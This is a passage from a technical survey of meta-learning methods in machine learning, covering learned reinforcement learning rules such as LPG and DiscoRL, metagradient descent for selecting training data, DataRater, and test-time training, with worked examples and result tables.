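After every 20 time steps, an LSTM goes through the agent's recent experience from the last step to the first. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights change in the direction

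$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first part makes the chosen action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves $y$ towards its target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the second part. The LSTM does not receive the observation or the list of available actions as input, so the same LSTM can train agents for very different games.

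The outer loop backpropagates through several agent updates and changes the LSTM's weights to raise the return the agents earn afterwards. Most self-tuning agents backpropagate through only one update, which would be too few here because a prediction with no preset meaning affects the policy only in later updates. Suppose $y$ is a single number that starts at 0. The rule sets its target to $w$ times the reward, and each update moves $y$ halfway to the target. The same update also shifts the policy by half of $v$ times the current $y$. With a reward of 1, the first update changes $y$ to $w/2$ but does not change the policy. $w$ first affects the policy in the second update, which shifts it by $vw/4$.

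After one update, the policy has not changed, so the derivatives with respect to $v$ and $w$ are both zero. After two updates, they are $w/4$ and $v/4$. Each derivative is small until the other parameter has grown, because storing information helps only if the rule also uses it.

Oh and colleagues found meta-training hard and unstable. They penalized overconfident policies and predictions, as well as large targets, and automatically chose a learning rate for each environment. Removing any one of these measures tended to make training very unstable. A version that kept an ordinary value function and learned only the policy update was stable without the penalties, but it produced a much worse rule.

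The meta-training set had 15 toy environments. In most of them, an agent moves around a grid and collects objects. In the others, the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on most of the 15. It had also learned something very like a value function. A small network could recover the true values of grid-world states from $y$ alone, both at the discount factor in use, 0.995, and at lower ones down to 0.9. An ordinary value estimate at 0.995 contained too little information to recover the values at the lower discount factors.

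Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than its meta-training environments. The agents beat human players on 14 games. LPG performed worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, such as Tutankham. On Yars' Revenge, it settled early on a poor policy. The researchers also had to choose the agents' hyperparameters for Atari by hand. Agents exceeded human level on more games when meta-training included more toy environments, and toy environments with delayed rewards helped most. This suggested that meta-training on a larger and harder set of environments might improve LPG further.

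### The DiscoRL update

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule learned from the experience of many agents. A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy and two prediction vectors with no preset meaning, $y$ for each state and $z$ for each action in that state. It also makes some predictions with preset meanings, most importantly the action value $q$, the return it expects after taking a particular action.

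A meta-network with weights $\eta$ takes in the rewards and the agent's own outputs and produces a target for the policy, for $y$ and for $z$. The agent then takes a gradient step on the loss

$$L(\theta) = D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains the predictions with fixed meanings. The policy target now gives a desired probability for every action, whereas LPG only scored the action that the agent took. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target is 80% for the first, a gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities raises the first action to about 65%.

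The meta-network also has a memory that lasts from one agent update to the next. The rule can therefore behave differently late in an agent's training, or in a game with unusually large rewards, even though $\eta$ stays fixed after meta-training.

Meta-training starts with random $\eta$, so the targets are meaningless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates the agents' performance and adjusts $\eta$ with the same kind of meta-gradient as in self-tuning agents, but backpropagates through a sliding window of 20 agent updates.

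Each agent trained for between 20 million and 200 million environment steps before a new one replaced it, so 20 updates cover only a small part of its training, which could lead to short-horizon bias. However, the population contains agents of different ages, so the outer loop gets evidence about late learning as well as early learning.

### Mixed-mode differentiation

Backpropagating through even 20 updates takes a lot of memory. The backward pass multiplies a vector by the Hessian of the agent's loss at each update. Standard software does this by applying reverse-mode differentiation twice, which requires storing the intermediate values of both the forward pass and the inner backward pass. Kemaev and colleagues replaced one of the reverse passes with forward mode, which carries a rate of change along with each value and can discard both after use.

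The loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2$ has gradient $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$, which is $(4, 1)$ at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$. To multiply the Hessian by the vector $(1, 0)$, we replace $\theta_1$ with $1+\epsilon$ in the gradient and ignore $\epsilon^2$, which gives $(4 + 4\epsilon,\ 1 + 2\epsilon)$. The coefficients of $\epsilon$ are the product, $(4, 2)$. The backward recurrence needs the vector times the Hessian, while forward mode gives the Hessian times the vector, but the two are equal because a Hessian is symmetric.

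Compilers did not make this change automatically because the Hessian never appears explicitly in the program. Kemaev and colleagues rewrote the update to take the gradient as a separate argument, which requires only a few lines of code. For transformers, the memory saving grows with the number of layers, because the standard method stores values for every layer while the mixed method can reuse a single buffer.

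They measured the memory for intermediate values on language models of 44 million to 16 billion weights. For the largest, this memory fell by a factor of 23 to 25 on TPUs and about 10 on GPUs. Above a billion weights, nobody could have run the standard version for comparison, because it would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available chip. In their main sweep of smaller models, the time per outer step fell by a median of 12%.

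Oh and colleagues combined this with checkpointing, lower-precision arithmetic, and moving parameters out of the chips' memory ahead of time. Their framework could run hundreds of agents in parallel, and they made every part of it deterministic so that, after a hardware failure, a run could resume exactly where it had stopped.

According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), meta-training the larger of the two DiscoRL rules took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. VeLO's meta-training took over 20 times as much, even if we count each of DiscoRL's cores as a whole TPU. DiscoRL still used far more compute than most academic groups could afford for one experiment.

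### Results on Atari and on other games

Oh and colleagues meta-trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games. It reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, where 1 is human level, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians reported for the self-tuning agents.

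Each agent in this test started from new weights, but the rule had been learned on the same 57 games. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that the rule works well in general. Hand-designed rules have a milder version of this problem, since researchers developed many of them with Atari in mind.

The results on other games are more informative because Disco57 was not meta-trained on them. Oh and colleagues used it to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on three games that differ greatly from Atari, namely Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a text-based dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). They report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing methods across their benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than those used to discover it.

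The second rule, Disco103, added ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to meta-training, so only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban remain as tests of transfer. Oh and colleagues found that rules improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 was stronger than Disco57, but this comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of additional training.

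The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in all. A standard Atari evaluation uses 200 million steps per game, so testing three versions of a hand-designed rule on the full benchmark would use as much experience. This makes the outer-loop gradient look very efficient, although the count covers only one successful discovery run and leaves out whatever experiments the team needed to make meta-training work.

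### The discovered and the hand-designed parts

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions in Disco57 carry information about events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy (how randomly the agent acts). The researchers had not specified either one as a prediction target. A value function doesn't directly provide information about changes in entropy.

But performance fell when Oh and colleagues removed the hand-designed value function, so the discovered predictions had not made it unnecessary. In this respect DiscoRL is less ambitious than LPG, which had to find its own substitute for a value function and did so on toy problems. DiscoRL achieves much more, but with the value function supplied, so its Atari score does not show that a meta-network can find all the main ideas of reinforcement learning by itself.

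People made several other decisions too:

| Part of the algorithm | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|
| Policy target | meta-network |
| Meaning and targets of $y$ and $z$ | meta-network |
| Use of memory between updates | meta-network |
| Action-value target | people |
| Form of the loss | people: divergence between outputs and targets |
| Type of action | people: discrete choices only |
| Environments for meta-training | people |
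| Outer-loop objective and its gradient estimator | people |

The action-value part alone contains many small choices, which *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes in detail. A fixed function first compresses large values, and the agent then represents each value as probabilities over 601 points between $-300$ and 300. To read the value back, the agent averages the points, weighted by their probabilities, and inverts the function. Restricting the actions to discrete choices also excludes many robot-control tasks, which require a continuous force or angle.

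The choice of environments had a large effect. When Oh and colleagues meta-trained a rule on grid worlds instead of Atari games, it did much worse on Atari. Meta-training on easy problems may never produce the situations that a better rule would handle differently. The designer therefore has to assemble a set of problems that leads to a good update rule, instead of writing the rule directly.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) tries to automate this choice too. It adapts the grid worlds used to meta-train LPG-style rules, favouring those where the learned rule performs worst relative to a reference algorithm.

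### Discovery on randomly generated games

Gaspard, an independent researcher, replaced the games with random neural networks. In each of his 16 training games, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and a network with fixed random weights computes the next state. The agent gains reward by matching a random strategy and by reaching states that another random network scores highly. He selected games in which a hand-designed algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns of actions.

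Meta-training followed DiscoRL's procedure with small agents. It took 616 GPU-hours and 225 million agent steps, less than 1% of the 34.2 billion used for Disco57. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, outperformed the randomly initialized rule it started from on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. The table gives the average scores on those six games after 4 million steps, with five agents per game. DQN is a well-known hand-designed algorithm that learns action values.

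| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.72 | −227.08 | −97.19 | −82.49 |
| LunarLander | −184.60 | 47.38 | 93.66 | 188.23 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 149.96 | 178.08 | 219.77 | 297.13 |
| Q*bert | 160.75 | 281.85 | 873.60 | 408.95 |
| Seaquest | 74.88 | 189.48 | 440.52 | 388.52 |

The procedure can thus learn something useful from artificial games with a small fraction of DeepMind's compute. GREMLIN did worse than DQN on all six games, and its results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard made only one discovery run, which isn't enough to tell whether longer meta-training, more varied games or better luck would close the gap.

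Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, although both were in its meta-training set. The conditions were unfavourable to Disco103 because the agents were small, received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images, and trained for only 4 million decisions. The published Atari evaluation used large image-processing networks and 200 million steps. The result doesn't contradict the *Nature* paper, but a user with a small agent and a short run shouldn't assume that Disco103 will beat a simple older algorithm.

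### Independent tests of Disco103

Oh and colleagues released their code and the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can test the rule without repeating its meta-training. Luo converted it to PyTorch and checked that the two versions gave almost identical outputs on the same data. He then used small games to study the memory that the meta-network carries between updates.

In one test, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. On Catch, a game about catching a falling object, agents scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, agents reached that score only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory apparently helps the rule adapt to very small rewards, whereas a fixed formula would need an explicit correction.

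An unsuitable memory can also hurt performance. Luo gave new agents with tiny rewards the memory of an agent trained with huge rewards. The new agents scored 0.53 when the memory could change during training and only 0.02 when he restored the old memory after every update. With the memory of an agent that had also trained with tiny rewards, they scored 0.90 and 0.93, respectively.

Disco103 had mixed results against hand-designed algorithms. It scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 on a version of Catch that never restarts, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task. In DeepSea, which tests exploration by placing the reward at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103 solved most runs up to a depth of 12, the same depth that DQN and A2C reached.

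Luo also found that one apparent advantage of Disco103 came from the experimental set-up. When he reversed the actions in Catch partway through training, Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 in the area under the recovery curve. But DQN had been learning from a larger store of old experience, most of it now misleading. With stores of equal capacity, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and when Luo emptied the store at the reversal, it trailed by 0.315.

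### Learning alongside other agents

The environments used to meta-train Disco103 contain one learning agent. If a partner is also learning, its behaviour changes during training, and so does the right response. Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in this situation in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*. Their main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the widely used policy-gradient algorithm PPO.

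A team's score can rise without both agents improving. $J(F, P)$ is the return when agent $F$ works with partner $P$, and the subscripts 0 and $T$ mark the agents before and after training. Luo and Li compare the team's gain, $J(F_T, P_T) - J(F_0, P_0)$, with the gain from replacing only $F_0$ with $F_T$, $J(F_T, P_0) - J(F_0, P_0)$.

On a navigation task, where robots must reach their goals without getting in each other's way, a short training run raised the team's return by 1.066. When Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner as it was before training, the return was 0.119 lower than the original team's. The team's improvement therefore came from the partner's learning and from habits that worked only for that pair. After training for eight times as long, about a million steps, Disco103 slightly outperformed MAPPO, both with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones.

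The difference was larger in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. MAPPO scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with but only 2.99 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 9.96 for Disco103. Luo and Li attribute much of this to collisions. Agents trained with MAPPO blocked or ran into unfamiliar partners 28% of the time, while those trained with Disco103 did so 13% of the time.

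In a third task, robots flying in a flock shelter each other from the wind. Disco103 did well when its partner learned from their shared experience. It did much worse when the partner learned in a separate copy of the environment, and worse still as the sheltering effect became stronger.

The Overcooked result is encouraging for a rule meta-trained without partners. However, the Disco103 and MAPPO agents also differed in network size, value estimation and use of stored experience. Luo and Li varied learning rates and exploration settings and ran several architectural controls, which makes a simple tuning error unlikely, but they still compared two complete systems rather than isolating the learning rule. Luo is an author of both papers, so they are not independent assessments of Disco103.

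### Full replication and language models

These studies test the published rule or repeat the procedure at a small scale. No independent group has publicly reported repeating the full discovery run, so it's unclear how much the rule's quality would vary between runs. Anyone with enough compute could repeat it, because DeepMind has released the meta-training code.

There is also no public evidence that anyone has used a DiscoRL rule successfully to train a language model. In the Hugging Face forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, a developer describes converting Disco103 to PyTorch to try this, but gives no results. Luo notes that language models trained by reinforcement learning use human-designed objectives such as PPO and GRPO.

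Language models choose among discrete actions, since they select each token from a fixed vocabulary. But that vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, while an Atari game has at most 18 actions. DiscoRL uses 601 numbers for the value of each action, so a direct adaptation would output about 60 million numbers at every position in the text, not counting the predictions $z$. A developer would have to redesign this part of the agent and probably repeat the meta-training on language tasks, where a single agent's lifetime takes far more compute than it does in a game.

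## Metagradient descent: choosing training data by differentiating through training

DiscoRL's outer loop backpropagates through 20 agent updates at a time. Engstrom and colleagues found a way to backpropagate through complete training runs of thousands of steps. They call the method metagradient descent and used it mainly to choose training data. Data selection suits meta-gradients because every candidate example can have its own meta-parameter.

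### Replaying the training run

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. Maclaurin and colleagues recovered them by running training backwards, which works only for certain optimizers. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm instead reruns training forwards from saved states. The repeated steps must match the originals exactly, so the program fixes the data order, the augmentation and all other randomness.

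REPLAY splits the run into $k$ equal segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns training through the last segment, splits that segment into $k$ smaller ones and saves their starting states. It continues until it holds $k$ consecutive states, backpropagates through those steps, deletes the states and moves to the preceding segment. It stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and performs the equivalent of $1+\log_k T$ training runs.

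Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and $k$ is 10. The program first saves states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. It restarts from state 900 and saves every tenth state, then restarts from state 990 and saves every state. After backpropagating through the last ten steps, it restarts from state 980, and so on back to the beginning. There are $\log_{10} 1{,}000 = 3$ levels of splitting, and each level replays about one full run, so the total is about four runs, including the original.

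The program holds at most about 30 states in memory at once. For a billion-weight model trained with Adam, they take about 360 gigabytes, less than half of what saving one state every $\sqrt{T}$ steps would take. With $k=2$ the program would hold only about 20 states but would need 11 runs.

These counts exclude differentiating through each training step, which takes two to three times as many operations as the step's backward pass. The implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and cannot use the specialized software that speeds up attention in ordinary training.

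### Why exact gradients were not enough

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the meta-gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the meta-parameters. REPLAY computed them exactly, but the final loss changed too abruptly with the meta-parameters, as in the chaotic runs that Metz and colleagues had studied. Evolution strategies can work on such a loss but would need far too many runs for millions of meta-parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues changed the training routine instead.

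One source of infinite values is Adam, which divides each update by the square root of $v$, a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which is infinite at $v=0$. Adding a small constant inside the square root prevents this. For language models they used $10^{-7}$, which limits the derivative to about 1,600.

Other causes are harder to find by inspecting the formulas, so they devised a test. Gradient descent works well on a function whose gradient changes slowly. If the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, then a step of size $1/\beta$ lowers $f$ by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2\beta)$. Finding $\beta$ for a training run would require checking every possible setting. Empirical metasmoothness replaces this with three training runs, at meta-parameters $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$, where $v$ is a random direction and $h$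 is a small number. If the final weights are $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$, the score is

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\theta^{(1)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\bigr)\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(1)}_i\bigr)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \bigl|\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\bigr|.$$

A weight adds to the score if it moves in the same direction both times and subtracts from it if it reverses. Weights with a larger net movement count for more. Suppose a model has two weights. The first rises by 0.3 and then by 0.2, while the second rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.2. Their net movements are 0.5 and 0.1 in size, so the score is $(0.5-0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67. The maximum score is 1, which occurs when no weight reverses.

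Engstrom and colleagues measured this score for many versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The meta-parameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images, about three million numbers in all. Standard versions scored poorly. Widening the layers and scaling down the final outputs raised the score. So did placing batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch, before the activation function instead of after it. Batch size also affected the score.

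The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best, and in a later experiment a metasmooth routine reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the corresponding standard one. Another experiment tested whether the score predicts useful meta-gradients by following the meta-gradient to raise the validation loss. This worked much better on the smoother versions, which is good evidence for the score, although it comes from one small network, with smoothness measured at one point in one direction. The method also requires someone to search over training routines by hand before the outer loop can start.

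Meta-gradients from a smooth routine are of limited use unless their results also apply to the standard routine. An experiment on data poisoning, which corrupts part of a training set to damage the model, suggests that they do. Engstrom and colleagues used meta-gradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same limits. Accuracy also fell, from 92.8% to 82.6%, when they used the altered images in the standard routine.

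### From data weights to data counts

For data selection, let $c_i$ be the number of copies of example $i$ in the training set. A count of zero leaves the example out. Counts are whole numbers, so the outer loss has no derivative with respect to them, and Engstrom and colleagues relax the choice at a single training step. The model trains normally on the current counts, but at that step the loss becomes

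$$\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \ell(x;\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\ell(x_i;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the second sum covers every candidate. All the $z_i$ are zero, so the extra term does not alter training. It still has a derivative. The meta-gradient $g_i$ estimates how the final loss would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight at that step. The program then updates a random subset of the counts,

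$$c_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; c_i - m_i\,\operatorname{sgn}(g_i)\bigr),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for examples in the subset and 0 for the rest. Suppose three examples have counts of 1, 0 and 2 and meta-gradients of 0.03, $-0.2$ and $-0.01$, and the subset contains the first two. The first example would raise the loss, so its count falls to 0. The second would lower the loss, so its count rises to 1. The third keeps its two copies. The program trains a new model on the new counts and repeats the process.

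Using only the sign keeps the counts whole, so there is no final rounding step to undo the result, as there was with DARTS. The relaxation has a different weakness, which is that it measures the effect of an extra copy of an example at only one training step. Engstrom and colleagues chose this step for its metasmoothness and treat the effect there as an estimate of the effect throughout training. For CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, they chose step 2,800 of 3,125. The backward pass therefore covers only the last 325 steps, and the gradient cannot show that an example is most useful early in training.

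### Results on images and instructions

DataComp is a competition to choose the best training data for a fixed model and training procedure. Its small track offers 12.8 million image-caption pairs, about 80% of which were still online, and scores the trained CLIP model on 38 tasks. Metagradient descent beat the previous leader, EcoDatum, by about as much as EcoDatum beat randomly chosen data, and it overtook earlier methods within a few outer steps. However, the outer loss used separate examples from 27 of the 38 tasks, so the outer loop fitted the data to this benchmark, and other uses might benefit less.

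In the second test, Engstrom and colleagues chose data from a pool of 270,679 examples to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, to follow instructions. The targets were BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Their comparison included LESS, an earlier method that selects examples by their estimated influence on the target task.

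| Fine-tuning data | BBH accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7 | 42.5 |

The BBH test has 920 questions, so the gain there is about 14 more correct answers, which could be luck. The MMLU test has 18,721 questions, so its gain of 1.3 points is less likely to be chance.

The outer loop also overfitted. It adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on 23 examples for BBH or 57 for MMLU. The loss on separate validation examples also improved, but the gap between the two losses widened with each outer step, and in some runs too many steps made the validation loss worse. Engstrom and colleagues used only part of the target set at each step and selected the final dataset using validation examples. Lorraine and colleagues had seen the same problem when they tuned 50 million penalties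 on 50 validation images.

Metagradient descent showed no such advantage on learning rates. On CIFAR-10, 50 outer steps turned a poor constant rate into a schedule that matched the best of over 1,000 tried in a grid search. But a grid search can run all its trials at once, while outer steps must run one after another. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method to tune a few well-studied hyperparameters.

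### DataRater

A list of counts covers only the examples in the pool. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to rate any text, so that developers could apply it to new data. The rater is a transformer whose 50 million parameters are the meta-parameters. It gives each text $x_i$ in a batch a rating $r_i$, and a softmax turns the ratings into weights $p_i$. The inner model then trains on the weighted gradient $\bar g = \sum_i p_i \nabla \ell(x_i;\theta)$.

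For one step of plain gradient descent, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to a rating is

$$\frac{\partial V(\theta')}{\partial r_i} = -\eta\,p_i\,\nabla V(\theta')\cdot\bigl(\nabla \ell(x_i;\theta)-\bar g\bigr).$$

A text's rating rises if its gradient would lower the outer loss more than the batch average does. Calian and colleagues backpropagated through two updates; they also tried one, four and eight, and found that more than two made little difference. To steady the meta-gradient, they averaged it over eight inner models of 400 million weights and restarted these periodically, so that the rater was trained on models at different stages of training. They kept memory use manageable with Kemaev and colleagues' mixed-mode differentiation.

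They trained a separate rater for each of three text collections, with held-out text from the same collection as the outer loss. The finished rater discards the lowest-rated texts instead of weighting them. A sweep on models with 50 million weights set the share to discard, and the best share stayed the same up to a billion weights. The table gives the accuracy of billion-weight models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage:

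| Training text | Share discarded | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered by DataRater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, least cleaned | 75% | 41.47 | 46.15 |
| C4/noclean, partly cleaned | 50% | 34.97 | 36.90 |
| C4, most cleaned | 10% | 50.32 | 50.81 |

Across four model sizes and seven measures, 73 of 84 results improved. In the best case, a billion-weight model matched the unfiltered result with 46.6% less compute, even with rating included. Meta-training the rater took about 58.4% as much compute as training one such model, so in that case two training runs are enough to save more compute than meta-training used.

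The table also shows the effect of hand-written filtering rules, which were used to produce C4, a more strictly filtered version of C4/noclean. A model trained on C4 without any learned filter scored 50.32% on HellaSwag, far above the 36.90% for C4/noclean with DataRater. The outer loss probably explains part of the gap. It measured how well models predicted more C4/noclean text, including its clutter, which is a poor guide to HellaSwag performance. On C4, where the rules had already removed most of the bad text, DataRater added little and slightly worsened the prediction of Wikipedia articles.

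Most of the low-rated texts from the Pile, such as garbled encodings, scanning errors and long tables of numbers, would look bad to a person too. But the rater also gave low ratings to text in several languages other than English, because over 97% of the Pile is in English. Calian and colleagues warn that a rater can amplify whatever bias the held-out text contains.

### A reusable map from examples to weights

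Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, replaced the rating network with a much simpler formula. They worked on reward models, which score a language model's responses and learn from pairs in which a judge preferred one response to the other. An existing text-embedding model turns the prompt and the two responses into 4,608 numbers, $\phi(x)$, and the weight of the pair is

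$$w(x) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,a\cdot\phi(x)+b}\bigr).$$

This gives a total of 4,609 meta-parameters in $a$ and $b$, regardless of the number of pairs. In a comparison on about 45,000 pairs, the formula did about as well as using a separate weight for each pair.

Driss and colleagues compute exact meta-gradients over segments that typically cover 5–10% of a training run, and update the data weights after each segment. This takes less compute than differentiating through the whole run for every update. Much shorter segments gave clearly worse results, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of learned data weights. Calian and colleagues saw no such problem when differentiating through only two updates, but the longest horizon they compared this with was eight, so a much longer one might have helped them too. DataRater was also meant to find text that speeds up learning in general,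 while Driss and colleagues wanted to adapt broad data to a specialized use.

The hardest test used 155,577 pairs from ordinary users to train a reward model for science, mathematics and coding, and 6,796 expert-judged or verified pairs to compute the outer loss. Without learned weights, the test loss was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 from random guessing. Learning a separate weight for each pair lowered it to 0.5572. In a related comparison, learned weights reached 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that select examples by estimated influence.

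For a fixed number of specialized pairs, the best results came from keeping 250 for the outer loss and adding the rest to the training set. This worked better than adding all of them to the training set.

The outer loss can also measure something that works poorly as a training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted reward models whose average scores rank language models in the same order as human votes do. Training directly on a differentiable version of this ranking gave a correlation of 0.325 with the human order, worse than the 0.541 from standard training. Using it only as the outer loss raised the correlation to 0.625. In a larger test, they learned the formula on 50,000 pairs and applied it to 92,000. The correlation rose from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from learning a weight for every pair.

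Most of these experiments used a model with 500 million parameters. The learned data weights also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without further meta-gradients, and the formula still helped when the larger models trained on pairs that were not used to learn it. This kind of transfer is much easier than the kind attempted with VeLO, because a bad data weight makes one example count too much or too little, while a bad update rule can make the whole run diverge. Ilyas co-wrote this paper and the one that introduced metagradient descent, so these results are not an independent test of the approach.

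Other researchers use meta-gradients to create data. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write training examples, and calculates the rewards with the method of Engstrom and colleagues.

### Meta-gradients through test-time training

Data selection uses meta-gradients to prepare for an ordinary training run, but *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) uses them in pre-training itself. Its language model keeps training while it reads a long text, and uses its weights to store what it has read. In pre-training, the outer loop learns initial weights that make this later training work well.

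The model reads about 1,000 tokens at a time. It first predicts each group of tokens, then takes a gradient step on its prediction loss before reading the next group. If $W_0$ holds the initial weights and $\ell_i$ is the average loss on group $i$, the inner and outer loops are

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(W_{i-1}), \qquad \min_{W_0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(W_{i-1}).$$

Ordinary pre-training minimizes $\ell_i(W_0)$ instead, as if the weights never changed. In a small experiment without attention, test-time training after ordinary pre-training barely helped. With meta-gradients, the same network came close to a transformer with full attention.

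A text of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 inner updates, far fewer than an ordinary training run, so the outer loop can differentiate through all of them. This avoids short-horizon bias. There are many more meta-parameters than in the other cases, because they include all the initial weights of the language model.

Tandon and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 3 billion weights and trained the largest on 164 billion tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it had a lower prediction loss than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. Full attention compares each new token with all earlier ones, so it slows down as the text grows. Their model applies attention only to the last 8,000 tokens and uses its updated weights for the rest.

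The updated weights retain the general content of a text much better than its details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, the transformer with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the new model and 7% for a model with the same 8,000-token window but no test-time training.

Changing the attention, normalization or embedding layers in the inner loop also destabilized the outer loop, so the researchers let test-time training change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Updating on groups of fewer than 1,000 tokens caused instability too, even though more frequent updates would otherwise have improved the predictions.

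## Evolution and language models as alternatives to outer-loop gradients

Evolutionary search, which researchers used to choose architectures before DARTS, needs no derivative of the design. It therefore works even if the design is a computer program, which has no derivative with respect to its own text. More recently, researchers have used language models to write new versions of the design instead of making random changes.

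### A comparison on reinforcement learning rules

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways of learning parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm:

- **Black-box learning** represents the rule as a neural network and adjusts its weights, in most of the experiments by evolution strategies with a population of 64.
- **Black-box distillation** trains a second network, of the same size or with layers half as wide, to copy the first one's outputs on artificial inputs. The copy may lose some of the original's overfitting.
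- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a formula that gives the same outputs as the network.
- **Language-model proposal** gives OpenAI's o3-mini a working hand-designed algorithm and a description of the inputs. The model writes a new version in code, receives its score and tries again.

They did not evolve programs directly, because every candidate would need its own reinforcement learning run and GPUs cannot easily run many different programs in parallel.

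The methods had to learn three kinds of rule. The first, LPO, replaces the penalty that PPO places on large changes to the policy. The second, OPEN, is a learned optimizer whose inputs include the stage of training and the activity of each neuron. The third is a simpler optimizer that receives only the weight, its gradient and six momentum averages. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained on Ant or on four simplified Atari games, and tested the rules on ten environments in all, including other simulated robots and a survival game.

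| Learned rule | Inputs | Best in the meta-training environments | Best in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | evolved network and its copies | language model |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | language model | language model |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | evolved network or same-size copy | evolved network or same-size copy |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | evolved network | language model |

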